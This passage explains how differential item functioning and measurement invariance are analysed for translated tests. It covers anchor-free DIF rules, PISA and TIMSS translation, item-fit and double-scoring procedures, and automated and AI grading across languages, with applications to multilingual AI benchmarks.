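pair DIF = (difficulty of item i − difficulty of item j) in one group − (the same difference) in the other group

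Adding a constant to every difficulty in one group doesn't change the result of this formula, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of anchor. In the Swahili example, the pair DIF is 0 for any two of the first four items and 0.8 in absolute value for any pair that includes item 5. The items therefore form two clusters, one with the first four items and one with only item 5. Within a cluster, the differences in difficulty between items are the same in both languages.

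Clusters also explain the odd results for the trainee teachers. The six items seem to form three clusters: item 3 alone, items 14 and 16, and items 20, 22 and 24. After items 14 and 16 were removed, item 3 was the only one that differed from the rest.

An analyst can't decide which cluster is at fault without an argument about the content of the items. Bechger and Maris object that treating the largest cluster as the sound one rests on an opinion, which no data can prove or disprove. They add that an item could then have DIF in one test, where items like it are a minority, and no DIF in another, where they are the majority.

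Scores alone can't establish which items are faulty, but evaluators often have other evidence. A bilingual reader who finds the wrong weekday in a translated question knows which item to repair, whatever the size of its cluster. The pair method helps that reader decide where to look, but it can't find a fault that affects all the items equally, because a test on which every item is 1 logit harder has no pair DIF.

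A DIF analysis also needs many test-takers. In Bechger and Maris's simulations, samples of fewer than 500 people per group were too small to detect even moderate DIF between two items. Dhar and colleagues had only about a hundred AI models as test-takers.

### Methods that need no chosen anchors

Other methods still look for DIF in individual items but use a general rule to set the scale. According to *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023), detecting DIF without known anchors is an ill-posed problem without a further assumption, usually that few items have DIF. Each rule below relies on such an assumption. The last column gives the drop common to all items that analysts would find with each rule in the Swahili example if random error were negligible.

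| Rule | Assumption about the items | Common drop, in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Make the DIF average zero | DIF in favour of each language balances out | 1.16 |
| Treat DIF as random variation around zero | All items have some DIF, mostly small and in both directions | About 1.16 |
| Minimise the sum of absolute DIF | Usually, that more than half of the items have no DIF | 1.0 |
| Concentrate DIF in as few items as possible | A few items have nearly all the DIF | 1.0 |

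The first rule sets the common drop at the average of the five drops. Item 5 then has DIF of 0.64 logits, and the four other items appear slightly easier in Swahili, by 0.16 logits each. The second rule is a Bayesian method called approximate invariance, in which the analyst must also decide beforehand how much variation to expect.

Chen and colleagues use the third rule, which chooses the scale that gives the smallest sum of absolute DIF values. In a Rasch model, this puts the common drop at the median of the items' drops. In the example, the sum is 0.8 for a common drop of 1.0, 1.28 for a common drop of 1.16 and 5.8 for a common drop of zero. A common drop of zero corresponds to the explanation with five bad items, so an evaluator who adopts this rule has rejected that explanation before looking at any data. If the rule's assumption holds, the method gives valid confidence intervals and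 error rates for each item, which purification does not guarantee.

Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, apply the fourth rule with the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income or wealth. They slide one group's difficulties past the other's until the DIF is distributed as unequally as possible, so that a few items have a lot and most have little or none. In the example, the index reaches 0.8, its maximum for five items, when the common drop is 1.0. A plot of the index can have several peaks, which may reveal clusters of items. If every item has shifted equally, sliding the two sets of difficulties lines them up perfectly, and no item shows DIF.

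Suppose instead that the model is equally able in both languages, but the translator made three of the five items 1 logit harder and left the difficulty of the other two unchanged. The median drop is 1 logit, which the third rule counts as a loss of ability. The rule therefore passes the three bad items and flags the two good ones as too easy in Swahili.

Strobl and colleagues say that researchers cannot test the assumptions of balance or a sound majority in a real data analysis. They find a sound majority plausible for many tests because experts put a lot of work into the items. That argument is much weaker for a benchmark translated quickly by machine. Balance is doubtful too if most mistranslations make items harder. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF and DIF that mostly runs in one direction among the unsolved problems of these methods. When reasonable assumptions lead to different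 group averages, they recommend reporting the disagreement. In the Swahili example, that would mean publishing the gap under at least two rules.

### Levels of measurement invariance

Researchers who use factor analysis, a related family of statistical models, usually describe the same issues as levels of measurement invariance. The levels are easiest to explain with a version of the Rasch model that gives each item a slope, which measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers:

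log-odds of success = slope × ability − difficulty

Configural invariance, the weakest level, requires only that the same items measure the same ability in each language. Their slopes and difficulties may differ. A set of word problems would not meet this requirement if it measured mathematics in English but mostly reading in Swahili. With configural invariance alone, a researcher can say that the two versions measure the same kind of thing but cannot compare any numbers between them.

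Metric invariance requires equal slopes as well. A logit of ability is then the same size in both languages, so researchers can compare the differences between models across languages. If one model leads another by 0.6 logits in English and by 0.3 in Swahili, its lead really is smaller in Swahili. Unequal difficulties don't affect this comparison, and neither does a strict grader, as long as it is equally strict with both models.

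Scalar invariance adds the condition that each item has the same difficulty in every language. Researchers normally require this level before they compare averages, such as one model's ability in English with its ability in Swahili. Many tests reach it only in part, so analysts let the difficulties of a few items differ and use the rest as anchors.

Passing a statistical test of scalar invariance does not rule out an error that affects a whole language. If an analyst lets item 5 have a different difficulty in Swahili, the other four items pass perfectly, because the statistical model treats their common drop of 1.0 logits as a difference in average ability. They would pass just as well if a bad translation or a strict grader had caused the drop. The test can only confirm that the differences between the items' difficulties are the same in both languages. Comparing averages also requires assuming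 that neither the items nor the grader caused a common shift.

### Items scored by a program and items scored by an AI grader

A shift in grader severity does show up in a DIF analysis if it affects only some of the items. In many evaluations, a program scores numbers or multiple-choice answers by exact match, and an AI grader scores written answers. If the AI grader is stricter in Swahili, all the items it scores should become harder in that language, while the exact-match items should not.

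Suppose performance drops from English to Swahili by 0.4 logits on exact-match items and by 1.0 logits on AI-graded items. If everything else is equal, the AI grader is 0.6 logits stricter in Swahili. A drop of less than 0.4 logits on the AI-graded items would suggest that the grader is more lenient in Swahili. In either case, the 0.4-logit drop on the exact-match items could come from lower ability or harder questions.

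But everything else may not be equal. The difference between the two drops has three parts:

difference in drops = severity + difference in average extra difficulty + difference in loss of ability

The last two parts are zero only if the translators did equally well on both kinds of item and the model lost the same amount of ability on both. The comparison also requires the program to be equally strict in the two languages, and it may not be. The Kaggle program that rejected Bengali numerals, for example, was much stricter in Bengali than in English.

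A multiple-choice question in Swahili requires a model to read Swahili and pick a letter, while a question that asks it to explain its reasoning also requires it to write Swahili. A model that reads the language better than it writes it will lose more on the written items even if the grader is fair. More generally, Bechger, Maris and Verstralen interpret clusters of items as sets that measure different abilities, and the relation between those abilities varies between groups. They suggest reporting the difference between the groups separately for each cluster instead of removing the items in one cluster.

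Even a small change of format may produce clusters. Bechger and Maris compared 424 twelve-year-olds who took 15 puzzles on a computer with 572 who took them on paper. The puzzles asked for the order in a series of figures. They looked the same in both versions, but their relative difficulties differed, and the items fell into about three clusters of seven, three and five. The children were convenience samples, so some of the difference may come from who took which version. Bechger and Maris attribute the difference to how the items were presented, which doesn't involve a grader's judgement.

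Guessing also distorts the comparison. If a model's chance of knowing an answer falls from 40% to 20%, the drop is 0.98 logits. On a multiple-choice item with four options, where the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, its success rate falls from 55% to 40%, a drop of only 0.61 logits. The other 0.37 logits would make the AI grader look stricter. The comparison can also miss a real difference in grading. If the AI grader is 0.4 logits more lenient in Swahili and the model loses 0.4 logits more on written answers than on multiple choice, scores on both kinds of item will drop equally and the grader will seem consistent.

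A better comparison gives both graders the same answers, so the question, the translation and the model's ability are the same for both. For a mathematics problem, the program and the AI grader can both check whether the final number is correct. If they agree in English but the AI grader passes fewer answers in Swahili, at least one of them is applying a different standard in Swahili, and a person who reads the disputed answers can usually tell which. This works only for answers that a program can check, and evaluators need AI graders mostly for answers that a program can't check. For essays, the second grader has to be a person or another AI model, and many-facet models can then estimate how severe each grader is.

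## How do PISA and TIMSS keep translated questions comparable?

In PISA, several people translate and check each question before any pupil sees it. After the test, analysts in both PISA and TIMSS use the pupils' answers to look for items that still work differently in one language. This DIF analysis cannot detect a translation that makes every item slightly harder, so the programmes cannot rely on statistics alone.

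### From the source text to a national version

The German version of the glasses problem discounts every glass after the first instead of every second glass, and this difference can show what each step of PISA's procedure is for.

According to the OECD, the PISA 2022 procedure began with an assessment of how easy the English text was to translate. A reviewer at this stage could notice that "every second glass" is easy to misread and change it to "the second glass, the fourth glass and so on". This change would help every translator, whereas correcting the German version would help only pupils who take the test in German.

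PISA then supplied most of its material in two source languages, English and French. A French version of the glasses problem might say "un verre sur deux" ("one glass in two"), which rules out the German misreading. A translator with both texts can tell which details matter to the question and which come only from the English phrasing.

Two translators worked independently, and a third person reconciled their versions. If one wrote "jedes zweite Glas" (every second glass) and the other "jedes weitere Glas" (every further glass), the third person would notice the conflict and check the source. With only one translator, nothing would draw attention to the error. The method works best when the translators make different mistakes, and less well when both misread an ambiguous source.

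Independent verifiers then compared each national version with the English or French source. The PISA Consortium, the group of organisations that develops and runs the test for the OECD, appointed and trained these verifiers, who were native speakers of the country's language of instruction and knew about education systems. Verifiers can find mistakes that both translators made, as well as local changes that alter the task. For example, if a national team converts a price of $5 into 37 units of its own currency, the sentence is correct but the arithmetic is harder. *Translation Equivalence across PISA Countries*, a 2007 article by Aletta Grisay and colleagues, counts 77 national versions in 42 languages for PISA 2006.

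A faithfully translated item can still be harder in one country if pupils there have never studied the topic. National experts therefore also review the items, and PISA revises items and scoring guides in response. The OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* reports ratings from 68 national centres for the 2022 mathematics items. On average, the experts rated 86% of the items as standard curriculum material and 3% as outside the curriculum.

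Countries then try out the items on pupils in a field trial. A pupil who has only the translation may misread a clumsy sentence that a verifier who knows the English could understand. Analysts report how well each item fits the statistical model in each country, so that national teams can look for translation errors before the main survey. The samples are fairly small, however, so random error can hide a real fault or suggest a false one. In 2022 many participants also failed to run the trial as planned, possibly because of the pandemic. The group that reviewed the data for the OECD considered this especially serious for new participants.

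These steps are the main protection against a fault that affects a whole language, because a reader can compare a translation with its source without scores. But a verifier who finds the Swahili sentences generally longer and clumsier than the English ones cannot tell how many logits of difficulty that adds.

### The two-logit flag in TIMSS

After the main test, analysts look for DIF between countries, which TIMSS calls item-by-country interactions. *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data*, by Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, gives the example of a country whose students do well on the test as a whole but badly on an item that students in other countries found relatively easy.

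In the simpler of two checks, TIMSS analysts estimate the Rasch difficulty of every item separately in each country and flag an item for review if its difficulty in a country differs from the average across countries by more than 2 logits. That is a very large difference, about three times the 0.64 logits at which ETS category C begins. Making an item 2 logits harder lowers a 50% chance of success to 12%.

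The analysts also show a 95% confidence interval around each difference. Because they compare many countries at once, they widen the intervals with a Bonferroni correction, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%. With 60 countries, the interval would extend about 3.3 standard errors on either side instead of the usual 1.96.

Before comparing item difficulties across countries, the analysts set each country's average to zero, which removes any shift that affects all items equally. In the earlier Swahili example, the worst item would be only 0.64 logits harder than average, far below the two-logit threshold for flagging an item.

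TIMSS staff also plot each country's percentage of correct answers on every item against the international average. In a low-performing country, most points lie below the diagonal. A poor translation would produce the same pattern even if the pupils were as able as those in other countries.

The staff compare each country's results with its previous ones, and sometimes with its field test, and investigate changes that seem implausibly large. This could reveal a translation problem that is new in the latest test, but not one that has made every version in that language harder.

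### The RMSD statistic

The second check uses the root mean square deviation, or RMSD, which measures how far the results for an item in one group depart from what the international model predicts. PISA relies on it heavily. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) defines it like this:

RMSD = √( ∫ [observed(θ) − expected(θ)]² × f(θ) dθ )

Here θ is ability. Observed(θ) is the share of the group's pupils at that ability who answer correctly, and expected(θ) is the share predicted from the item's international parameters, which in PISA are a difficulty and a slope. f(θ) is the distribution of ability in the group, so the formula gives more weight to ability levels that are more common in the group. An RMSD of 0.10 means the observed and expected success rates typically differ by about ten percentage points.

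PISA analysts also calculate the mean deviation, or MD, which averages the differences without squaring them. Its sign shows whether the item is harder or easier than predicted, but differences in opposite directions cancel out.

The two items from the earlier discussion of logistic regression show how the statistics differ. In the table, the English success rates serve as the international prediction, and there are equal numbers of pupils at low, middle and high ability.

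| | Item harder at every level | Item that changes sides |
|---|---|---|
| Expected success, low to high ability | 40%, 60%, 80% | 30%, 50%, 70% |
| Observed success, low to high ability | 25%, 45%, 68% | 45%, 50%, 55% |
| MD | −0.14 | 0 |
| RMSD | 0.141 | 0.122 |

The Mantel–Haenszel method found no DIF in the second item, and the item's mean deviation is zero, but its RMSD is above PISA's threshold of 0.12.

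The shift in difficulty needed to reach the threshold depends on how easy the item is. For an item that half of pupils are expected to answer correctly, a drop of 12 percentage points is about 0.49 logits, close to Draba's half-logit convention. For an item that 95% are expected to answer correctly, the same drop is about 1.36 logits. A translator can therefore make a very easy item much harder in logits without its RMSD exceeding the threshold. An evaluator who applied the PISA threshold to a benchmark on which most AI models score 95% would miss many such items.

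TIMSS flags countries whose RMSD on an item is unusually far from the median, rather than using a fixed threshold. If the median is 0.04 and half of the values lie within 0.01 of it, a cutoff 4.5 times that distance from the median flags values above about 0.085. This works well when an item fits badly in one or two countries, but if it fits badly almost everywhere, the median rises and no country stands out.

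### What happens to an item that does not fit

TIMSS may delete the item for the country concerned, but Tyack and colleagues explain that this requires several kinds of evidence, not just a bad statistic. Staff check the test booklets against the translation review records and, if they are still unsure, consult the country's research coordinator. In a country with several languages, if staff find the error in only one version, they delete only the answers of pupils who took that version.

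TIMSS staff deleted few items from the 2023 results, most of them for translation problems. They found some of these problems by reviewing the countries' adaptations and others with the outlier method. Very few items showed severe DIF in the later analysis.

When an item misfits in a group, PISA usually keeps it but gives it a separate difficulty and slope for that group. Psychometricians call this partial invariance because the item's parameters are equal across most groups but not all. Each language version within a country counts as a separate group, so French-speaking and German-speaking pupils in Switzerland can have different parameters for the same item.

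The analysts start with one set of international parameters for each new item. For items from earlier surveys, they start with the values from 2018. They calculate the RMSD for every item in every group, release the worst cases and estimate the model again. They then repeat this with a lower threshold until they reach 0.12. The rules for PISA 2022 were:

| Result for an item in one group | Action |
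|---|---|
| RMSD of 0.12 or less | Keep the existing parameters |
| RMSD above 0.12 | Estimate separate parameters, if there are at least 250 answers |
| RMSD above 0.4 | Drop the item for that group |
| RMSD that stays above 0.18 even with separate parameters | Drop the item for that group |

Lowering the threshold gradually resembles purification. The software also releases as few parameters as possible. If an item is harder than expected in three language groups, for instance, the software first fits one new set of parameters for all three. This amounts to assuming that most items work the same way everywhere.

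The OECD argues that using separate parameters is better than keeping an item's international difficulty or dropping the item. If the item is mistranslated, keeping the international difficulty would make the pupils look weaker than they are. Dropping it would discard answers that still help to distinguish stronger from weaker pupils within the group.

But the item then no longer helps to compare that group with others. If all five items in the Swahili example had their own difficulties in that language, researchers could still use the answers to rank the Swahili test-takers by ability, but not to measure the gap between Swahili and English.

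If two groups each keep the international parameters for 85% of the items, but their released items are all different, they share those parameters for only 70% of the items. That still leaves many items for comparing the two groups.

### PISA 2022, Viet Nam and Jordan

In mathematics, the main subject of PISA 2022, the links between countries were mostly strong. The OECD reports that more than 85% of the items kept their international parameters in 115 of 125 country-by-language groups. These figures show that the items' relative difficulty was similar across languages, but they don't show whether their average difficulty was also similar.

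The clearest failure was Viet Nam's reading test, where 34 of the 87 items needed their own parameters (another annex to the same results gives 35). The OECD concluded that it could not establish a strong link between the reading results and the international scale, and published them with a warning. Viet Nam's mathematics and science results did not have this problem.

More than 50 reading items still had international parameters in Viet Nam, so losing the others makes the link only moderately less precise. If the shifts in difficulty vary between items with a standard deviation of half a logit, the standard error of the average shift is 0.05 logits with 87 items and 0.07 with 53. The greater worry is probably that whatever made 40% of the items misfit may have affected the rest too, by an amount too small or too uniform for the RMSD to reveal. If only 5% had misfit, it would be reasonable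 to suppose that the others worked as intended.

Language may not be the only cause, because Viet Nam was one of four countries that took the 2022 test on paper rather than on computers. In a study of puzzles, Bechger and Maris found that the medium alone can change which items are relatively hard.

Jordan switched from paper to computers for PISA 2022, and its reading and science results no longer matched the existing item parameters. According to the OECD, analysts could connect these results firmly to the international scale only by giving most of the linking items new parameters. This kept Jordan's reading results comparable with other countries', unlike Viet Nam's. But the same items had also linked Jordan's scores to its earlier ones, so the reviewers advised against comparing its results with previous years except in mathematics.

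The PISA 2025 results, published on 8 September 2026, cover 91 countries and economies. For details of data quality, the OECD refers readers to a technical report that was still forthcoming at the time, and it says it may have to adjust its judgements as new evidence on comparability emerges. The 2022 figures therefore show in more detail how the items worked, but they cannot show whether the link for Viet Nam has since improved.

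The OECD's existing technical standards for PISA cover how countries should run the survey. Its *Quality Standards for PISA* (2024), prepared for the programme's governing board, states that these standards do not address validity, fairness or comparability, and adds guidelines on all three.

### Why translated items change in difficulty

Fit statistics show where a problem is but not what caused it. One of the best-known studies of causes is *Identifying the Causes of DIF in Translated Verbal Items*, which Avi Allalouf, Ronald Hambleton and Stephen Sireci published in 1999. They examined the verbal part of the Israeli university entrance test, which applicants can take in Hebrew or in a Russian translation. They found DIF between the two languages in 34% of the items.

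DIF was more common among analogies, which ask for two words related in the same way as a given pair, than among sentence completions (65% versus 45%). An analogy consists of a few isolated words, so a translator can't use context to compensate when a word is rarer or has a slightly different meaning in the other language.

Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci identified four main causes:

- **Word difficulty.** A rare word in one language may have a common equivalent in the other.
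- **Item format.** The translation may make a sentence longer or move the gap that the test-taker has to fill.
- **Cultural relevance.** A topic may be familiar to one group and strange to the other.
- **Content.** The translation may change the meaning, as in the German glasses problem.

Only the last of these is a translation error in the usual sense. A bilingual reviewer who checks whether the two versions mean the same thing can approve an item whose vocabulary has become much easier in translation. This may be why statistical checks are still needed after reviewers have verified the translations.

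Most of the DIF in the analogies favoured the Russian speakers, so translation had made those items relatively easier. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that bad translations usually make items harder. If translation errors make some items harder and others easier, a rule that sets average DIF to zero is more plausible.

The percentages do not apply directly to other tests. Vocabulary items are unusually hard to translate because they test knowledge of the words themselves. A translated mathematics problem only has to convey the right quantities, and in PISA 2022 the great majority of mathematics items kept their international parameters. An AI benchmark of wordplay or idioms would probably resemble the Israeli test more than an arithmetic benchmark would.

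### Do the rankings depend on how analysts treat DIF?

In *Analyses of Model Fit and Robustness* (2014), Svend Kreiner and Karl Bang Christensen made the best-known case that DIF affects PISA's country rankings. They reanalysed the reading data from PISA 2006, when PISA used a Rasch model that gave each item essentially one difficulty for all countries. They found strong evidence that the model did not fit the data and very strong evidence of DIF. They also compared the official ranking with rankings from subsets of the items and from models that allowed for some of the DIF, and concluded that the official ranking was not robust.

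In 2015, the OECD introduced separate PISA parameters for language groups, to take better account of cultural and linguistic differences, and let items differ in slope. The results that Kreiner and Christensen criticised therefore come from a model that PISA no longer uses. But the newer method also involves a choice about DIF that can change a ranking.

Suppose country A does better than country B by 0.2 logits on each of eight items and worse by 1.4 logits on each of two others. If all ten items count equally, A is behind by 0.12 logits on average. If analysts give the two items separate parameters in A, only the other eight affect the comparison, and A is ahead by 0.2 logits.

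Which result is right depends on why A does badly on those two items. If a translator made them confusing, they should not count against A's pupils. But if they are the only questions on probability, and schools in A hardly teach it, the low scores reflect a real gap in mathematical knowledge. PISA does not aim to test only what is in each country's curriculum, so there is a good argument for counting the items in that case.

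Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke raise this objection in *Some Thoughts on Analytical Choices in the Scaling Model for Test Scores in International Large-Scale Assessment Studies* (2022). They argue that official results should depend as little as possible on a statistical model's assumptions, and that DIF between countries can be part of what a test is meant to measure. When PISA gives an item its own parameters in one country, that item stops counting in comparisons with other countries, whatever the reason for the misfit.

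The OECD argues that separate parameters reduce measurement error without introducing bias. This is convincing for mistranslated items, but for an item on a neglected topic it assumes what is in dispute. The RMSD is equally large in both cases, so the statistical rule cannot distinguish them. TIMSS staff look for a translation error or other concrete fault before they delete an item. This approach is less open to the same objection, although it takes more work and may leave unexplained DIF in the results.

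*Theoretical considerations on scaling methodology in PISA*, an OECD working paper, reviews the models that PISA uses at each stage, from estimating item parameters to estimating the distribution of ability in each country, and concludes on mathematical grounds that the scale is robust. Such an argument can show that the procedure is sound if its assumptions hold, but not whether the misfitting items in a particular country are mistranslated or show a real weakness.

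PISA's published margins of error do not include uncertainty about which items to release. The standard error for a country's average accounts for testing only a sample of pupils and for giving each pupil only some of the questions. But analysts calculate the averages as if they knew the item parameters exactly.

When PISA compares results over time, it includes a "linking error" in the uncertainty. *PISA 2025*, the Danish report on the survey's data and methods (Dietrich and Klingsbjerg-Besrechel, 2026), explains that this error reflects how precisely the repeated items connect one survey to the next. The standard error of a country's average in a single survey includes no similar term for how precisely the shared items connect one language to another.

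## How do PISA and TIMSS check scoring across languages?

If graders in two countries apply different standards, the scores are not comparable even when the translation is good. Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues report in *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* that programs scored about 80% of the items in TIMSS 2023. People scored the rest, mostly items where pupils write a sentence or an equation or make their own drawing. Each country trains its own graders, who read the answers in the language of the test.

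Because people score only about a fifth of the items, uneven grading has a limited effect on a country's result. If a country's graders are too strict and pass 10 percentage points fewer answers on every item they score, the country's average falls by about 2 points, assuming all items count equally. On an AI benchmark where an AI grader marks every answer, the same strictness would lower the score by 10 points.

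### Number formats and page layouts

The Kaggle program misread French-style thousands and marked correct answers in Bengali numerals wrong because it applied one scoring rule to numbers that pupils write differently from place to place. TIMSS staff convert decimal commas, thousands separators and other numerals to a common format before scoring. They need to know where each answer came from, because "1.250" is one thousand two hundred and fifty in German but one and a quarter in English.

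Bookbinder and colleagues explain that some items need a different layout in languages written from right to left, so the test software may store the answers differently. Suppose pupils must drag the smallest number into the first box, which is on the left in English but may be on the right in Arabic. A program that checks for the smallest number on the left would then mark every correct Arabic answer wrong.

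A DIF analysis may miss such an error if it affects many items, but staff can find it by running the program on a few answers they know are correct in each language.

### Scoring guides and training

For items that people score, TIMSS provides guides that describe what earns credit and give examples of right and wrong answers. Many examples show the bare minimum for credit, since fourth-graders often give incomplete explanations. Before the field test, the developers improve the guides with answers from a small pilot in English-speaking countries, so the borderline cases they clarify at this stage are in English. National teams would have to supply cases from other languages, such as a common misspelling in Russian or a regional synonym in Chinese.

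Training has two stages. At international meetings before the field test and the main survey, experts explain the scoring guides to representatives of each country, who then score practice answers and discuss any differences. The main training for 2023 covered 12 fourth-grade and 25 eighth-grade items. Representatives were told to judge the mathematics or science and not to penalise spelling, punctuation or grammar. They then train the graders in their own countries, using more examples from their own pupils.

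Under this system, if a country's representative comes home with too strict an interpretation of a scoring guide, all the graders there may learn it. Jung (2024) also points out in *Automated Scoring in International Large-Scale Assessments* that each country translates its own guides, so two countries that share a language may give their graders slightly different instructions.

### The three double-scoring studies

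TIMSS uses double scoring to check graders in three ways. Each agreement figure below is the range of the 2023 international averages across the two subjects and two grades, from Tyack and colleagues.

| Study | Answers, 200 per item | Graders compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a country | From the country's own pupils in 2023 | Two graders in that country | 94–97% |
| Over time | From the country's own pupils in 2019 | The country's 2019 and 2023 graders | 88–96% |
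| Across countries | From pupils in English-speaking countries in 2019 | Graders from different countries who are proficient in English | 83–94% |

The graders don't see each other's scores. If two graders in a country agree on less than 85% of the answers to an item, the software flags the item. Below 75%, staff mark it for further review, and below 60% they consider deleting it for that country.

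In the cross-country study, graders from 52 countries scored the fourth-grade answers and graders from 40 countries scored the eighth-grade ones. Analysts compared every pair of countries, which gives 1,326 comparisons for each fourth-grade answer. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Cross-Country Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* gives results item by item for the previous survey:

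| Grade and subject | Average agreement | Weakest item |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade mathematics | 96% | 81% |
| Fourth-grade science | 89% | 75% |
| Eighth-grade mathematics | 94% | 71% |
| Eighth-grade science | 89% | 76% |

Average agreement of 75% between pairs of countries can arise in different ways. The countries might all agree on half of the answers and split evenly on the other half, or about 15% of the countries might disagree with the rest on every answer. The first pattern suggests that the guide doesn't make clear how to score some common type of answer, while the second could mean that a few countries have misunderstood the guide. The average is the same in both cases, and the 2019 tables don't break it down by country.

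An average over so many pairs can also hide one country whose scoring is very unusual. With 52 countries, each is in only 51 of the 1,326 pairs, or 3.8%. If one country's graders wrongly failed 30% of the answers and all the others agreed perfectly, the average agreement would still be about 98.8%.

The 2023 range is lower than the 2019 averages, which ran from 89% to 96%, but the graders didn't necessarily become less consistent. The 2023 study used fewer items, with only three in mathematics at each grade. TIMSS had also moved some items from human to automatic scoring since 2019, and those left for people may have been harder to judge.

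### Why agreement can hide leniency

Agreement rates between graders don't reveal mistakes that the graders share. Suppose 120 of 200 answers deserve credit, and two graders both pass those 120 plus the same 20 poor answers. They agree on every answer, but the pass rate is 70% when it should be 60%. Graders with the same trainer and the same translated guide could easily be lenient in the same way. The study of scoring over time has this weakness too, because a country's graders may have been equally lenient in 2019 and 2023.

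Percent agreement also doesn't show whether one grader is stricter than the other. If two graders disagree on 20 of 200 answers, agreement is 90%. If one grader failed all 20 and the other passed them, their pass rates differ by 10 percentage points. But if each grader passed ten that the other failed, their pass rates are identical. To compare severity, an analyst needs at least the two pass rates.

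Agreement can even be high by chance. If two graders each pass 5% of the answers at random, they agree on 90.5% of them, because both fail most of the answers. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example kappa is 0. Jung found a similar case when comparing a country's graders with an automatic scorer on a physics item. They agreed on 95.6% of the answers, but kappa was −0.01. The sample was very small, and few pupils had answered correctly. Kappa does not detect shared leniency, however. It is 1, the highest possible value, for the two graders who both pass the same 20 poor answers.

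### The limits of scoring English answers

The cross-country study compares graders who had different trainers, so it can reveal some mistakes that the other two studies miss. If Georgian graders score the same English answers more strictly than Korean graders do, the answers can't be the reason. But the study shows only how these graders score English. A Georgian grader may be more or less strict with Georgian answers than with English ones. This difference is the grader-by-language effect, and a study that uses only English answers cannot measure it.

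Tyack and colleagues say it was not possible to check scoring with answers from all countries in every language. No grader could read them all, and two graders can be compared directly only on answers both can read. English is a practical choice because many graders know it.

Scoring standards may well change with the language. Graders have to decide whether a misspelled word is close enough to the right one, and they probably recognise more misspellings in their native language than in English. They also have to decide which synonyms to accept, and scoring English answers gives them no practice with synonyms in their own language.

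Jung found that countries scoring answers in the same language disagreed on an item about gravity. Of five countries where pupils answered in Russian, one marked certain misspelled answers wrong, while the other four accepted the same misspellings. Of three Chinese-speaking countries, two accepted a synonym for the key term and the third often did not. Jung suggests that the third country's translated guide may have omitted the synonym, or that its graders may not have known it. The English answers would not have revealed either disagreement.

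The study also doesn't cover new items, because it uses only items that were in the previous survey. Graders with good English may differ from their colleagues, for instance by being better at following training materials that originated in English, which could make the agreement figures too high. The figures could also be too low, because some graders may misunderstand an English answer that they would have understood in their own language.

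### Multiple coding in PISA

About a third of PISA's test items are open-ended. The OECD says that in 2022 at least two people graded, or "coded", some or all of the answers to each item that required human judgement. It evaluated the coders' reliability both within and across countries. The within-country comparisons have the same limitation as those in TIMSS.

The OECD's *Coding Reliability Studies* (2014), a chapter of the technical report on PISA 2012, describes coding guides prepared by the PISA Consortium, training for coders from different countries before both the field trial and the main survey, and an international coder review. Such a review can show whether coders in a particular language score more harshly, if the outside reviewers read the original answers and apply a common standard. But the reviewers must also be consistent across languages, which is just as hard to check.

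PISA has also automated some of this work. According to *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024), a program scored about 25% of the text answers in PISA 2018, across all countries, languages and subjects. It compares each new answer with answers that already have a verified score and, if it finds an exact match, assigns the same score. Exact matching doesn't require understanding the language, so the program works as well in Kazakh as in English whenever pupils give identical answers.

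Automatic scoring can also repeat human errors. If graders have accepted a wrong answer and nobody has corrected that score, every identical answer will receive credit. The computer matches answers literally, so a language with many spellings or word endings may leave more answers for people to score. The same paper describes a 2021 study in which automatic normalization, which removes superficial differences between answers, allowed the computer to score another 5.1% of text answers and reduced accuracy by only 0.5%.

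More flexible systems learn from earlier scores. *AI scoring for international large-scale assessments using a deep learning model*, an OECD working paper, reports a test with past PISA answers in reading and science. The AI scores gave almost the same distribution of results as the human scores, although a few items behaved differently. This shows that a model can reproduce human scoring in a multilingual test, but it is weaker evidence that the human scores were comparable, because a model trained on them can learn their errors. *Down the cascades of Omethi* (Kerzaby, Horbach and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a hierarchy of scoring methods for short PISA answers that is only partly automatic.

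### Translating the answers and scoring them with one network

TIMSS has begun to use machine translation to check graders in languages other than English. In 2023, its staff tried this on 16 items with short written answers. They translated the answers into English, corrected the spelling, reduced words to their stems and listed the common words in each answer. They then trained a neural network on 80% of the answers and their human scores, and compared its scores with the human scores on the remaining 20%. Average agreement ranged from 78% to 94% across items.

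Experts reviewed the disagreements, and the staff discussed possible grading problems when they reviewed the items. The network did not determine any pupil's score.

The main advantage is that a single network scores the answers from all countries. It receives only English words, with no label for the pupil's country or language, so it has little opportunity to learn a separate standard for each country. If Georgian graders are much stricter than the others, the network will pass many answers that they failed. But because the network learns its standard from all the graders together, it will be too lenient if they are all too lenient in the same way.

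Jung, Tyack and von Davier (2025), in *Towards the implementation of automated scoring in international large-scale assessments*, tested the approach on three science items in 42 languages. Their best version used either Google Translate or ChatGPT for each language, and switched to the other when a translation failed. They report that it agreed with human graders on 94.88% of the answers to the item where it did best.

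Jung's dissertation, which contains an earlier manuscript of the study, reports agreement of 92.5%, 94.2% and 94.9% on the three items. Two human graders in the same country agreed more often, on about 98% of answers. ChatGPT, with no training on human scores, agreed with the graders on 91% of the answers when it had only the question and the scoring guide.

In one country, the two graders agreed on 96.5% of the answers to the gravity item, so the usual double scoring showed no problem. But the network agreed with the human scores on only 54%, and the country's pupils had done far worse on this item than the international average. A native speaker found that the graders had rejected older terms and indirect explanations that deserved credit.

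This strictness accounted for only 12 of the 55 disagreements in the test sample. If the network and the graders had agreed on those 12 answers, agreement would still have been only about 64%. Jung also lists answers that other countries with the same language had scored differently. Low agreement with a network is therefore a reason to read the answers, but the size of the disagreement doesn't show how strict the graders were.

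The method works best for short answers that depend on a key word. It ignores word order, so the network can't distinguish "the Moon goes around the Earth" from "the Earth goes around the Moon". Jung acknowledges that longer answers, and items where right and wrong answers use the same words, need a different method.

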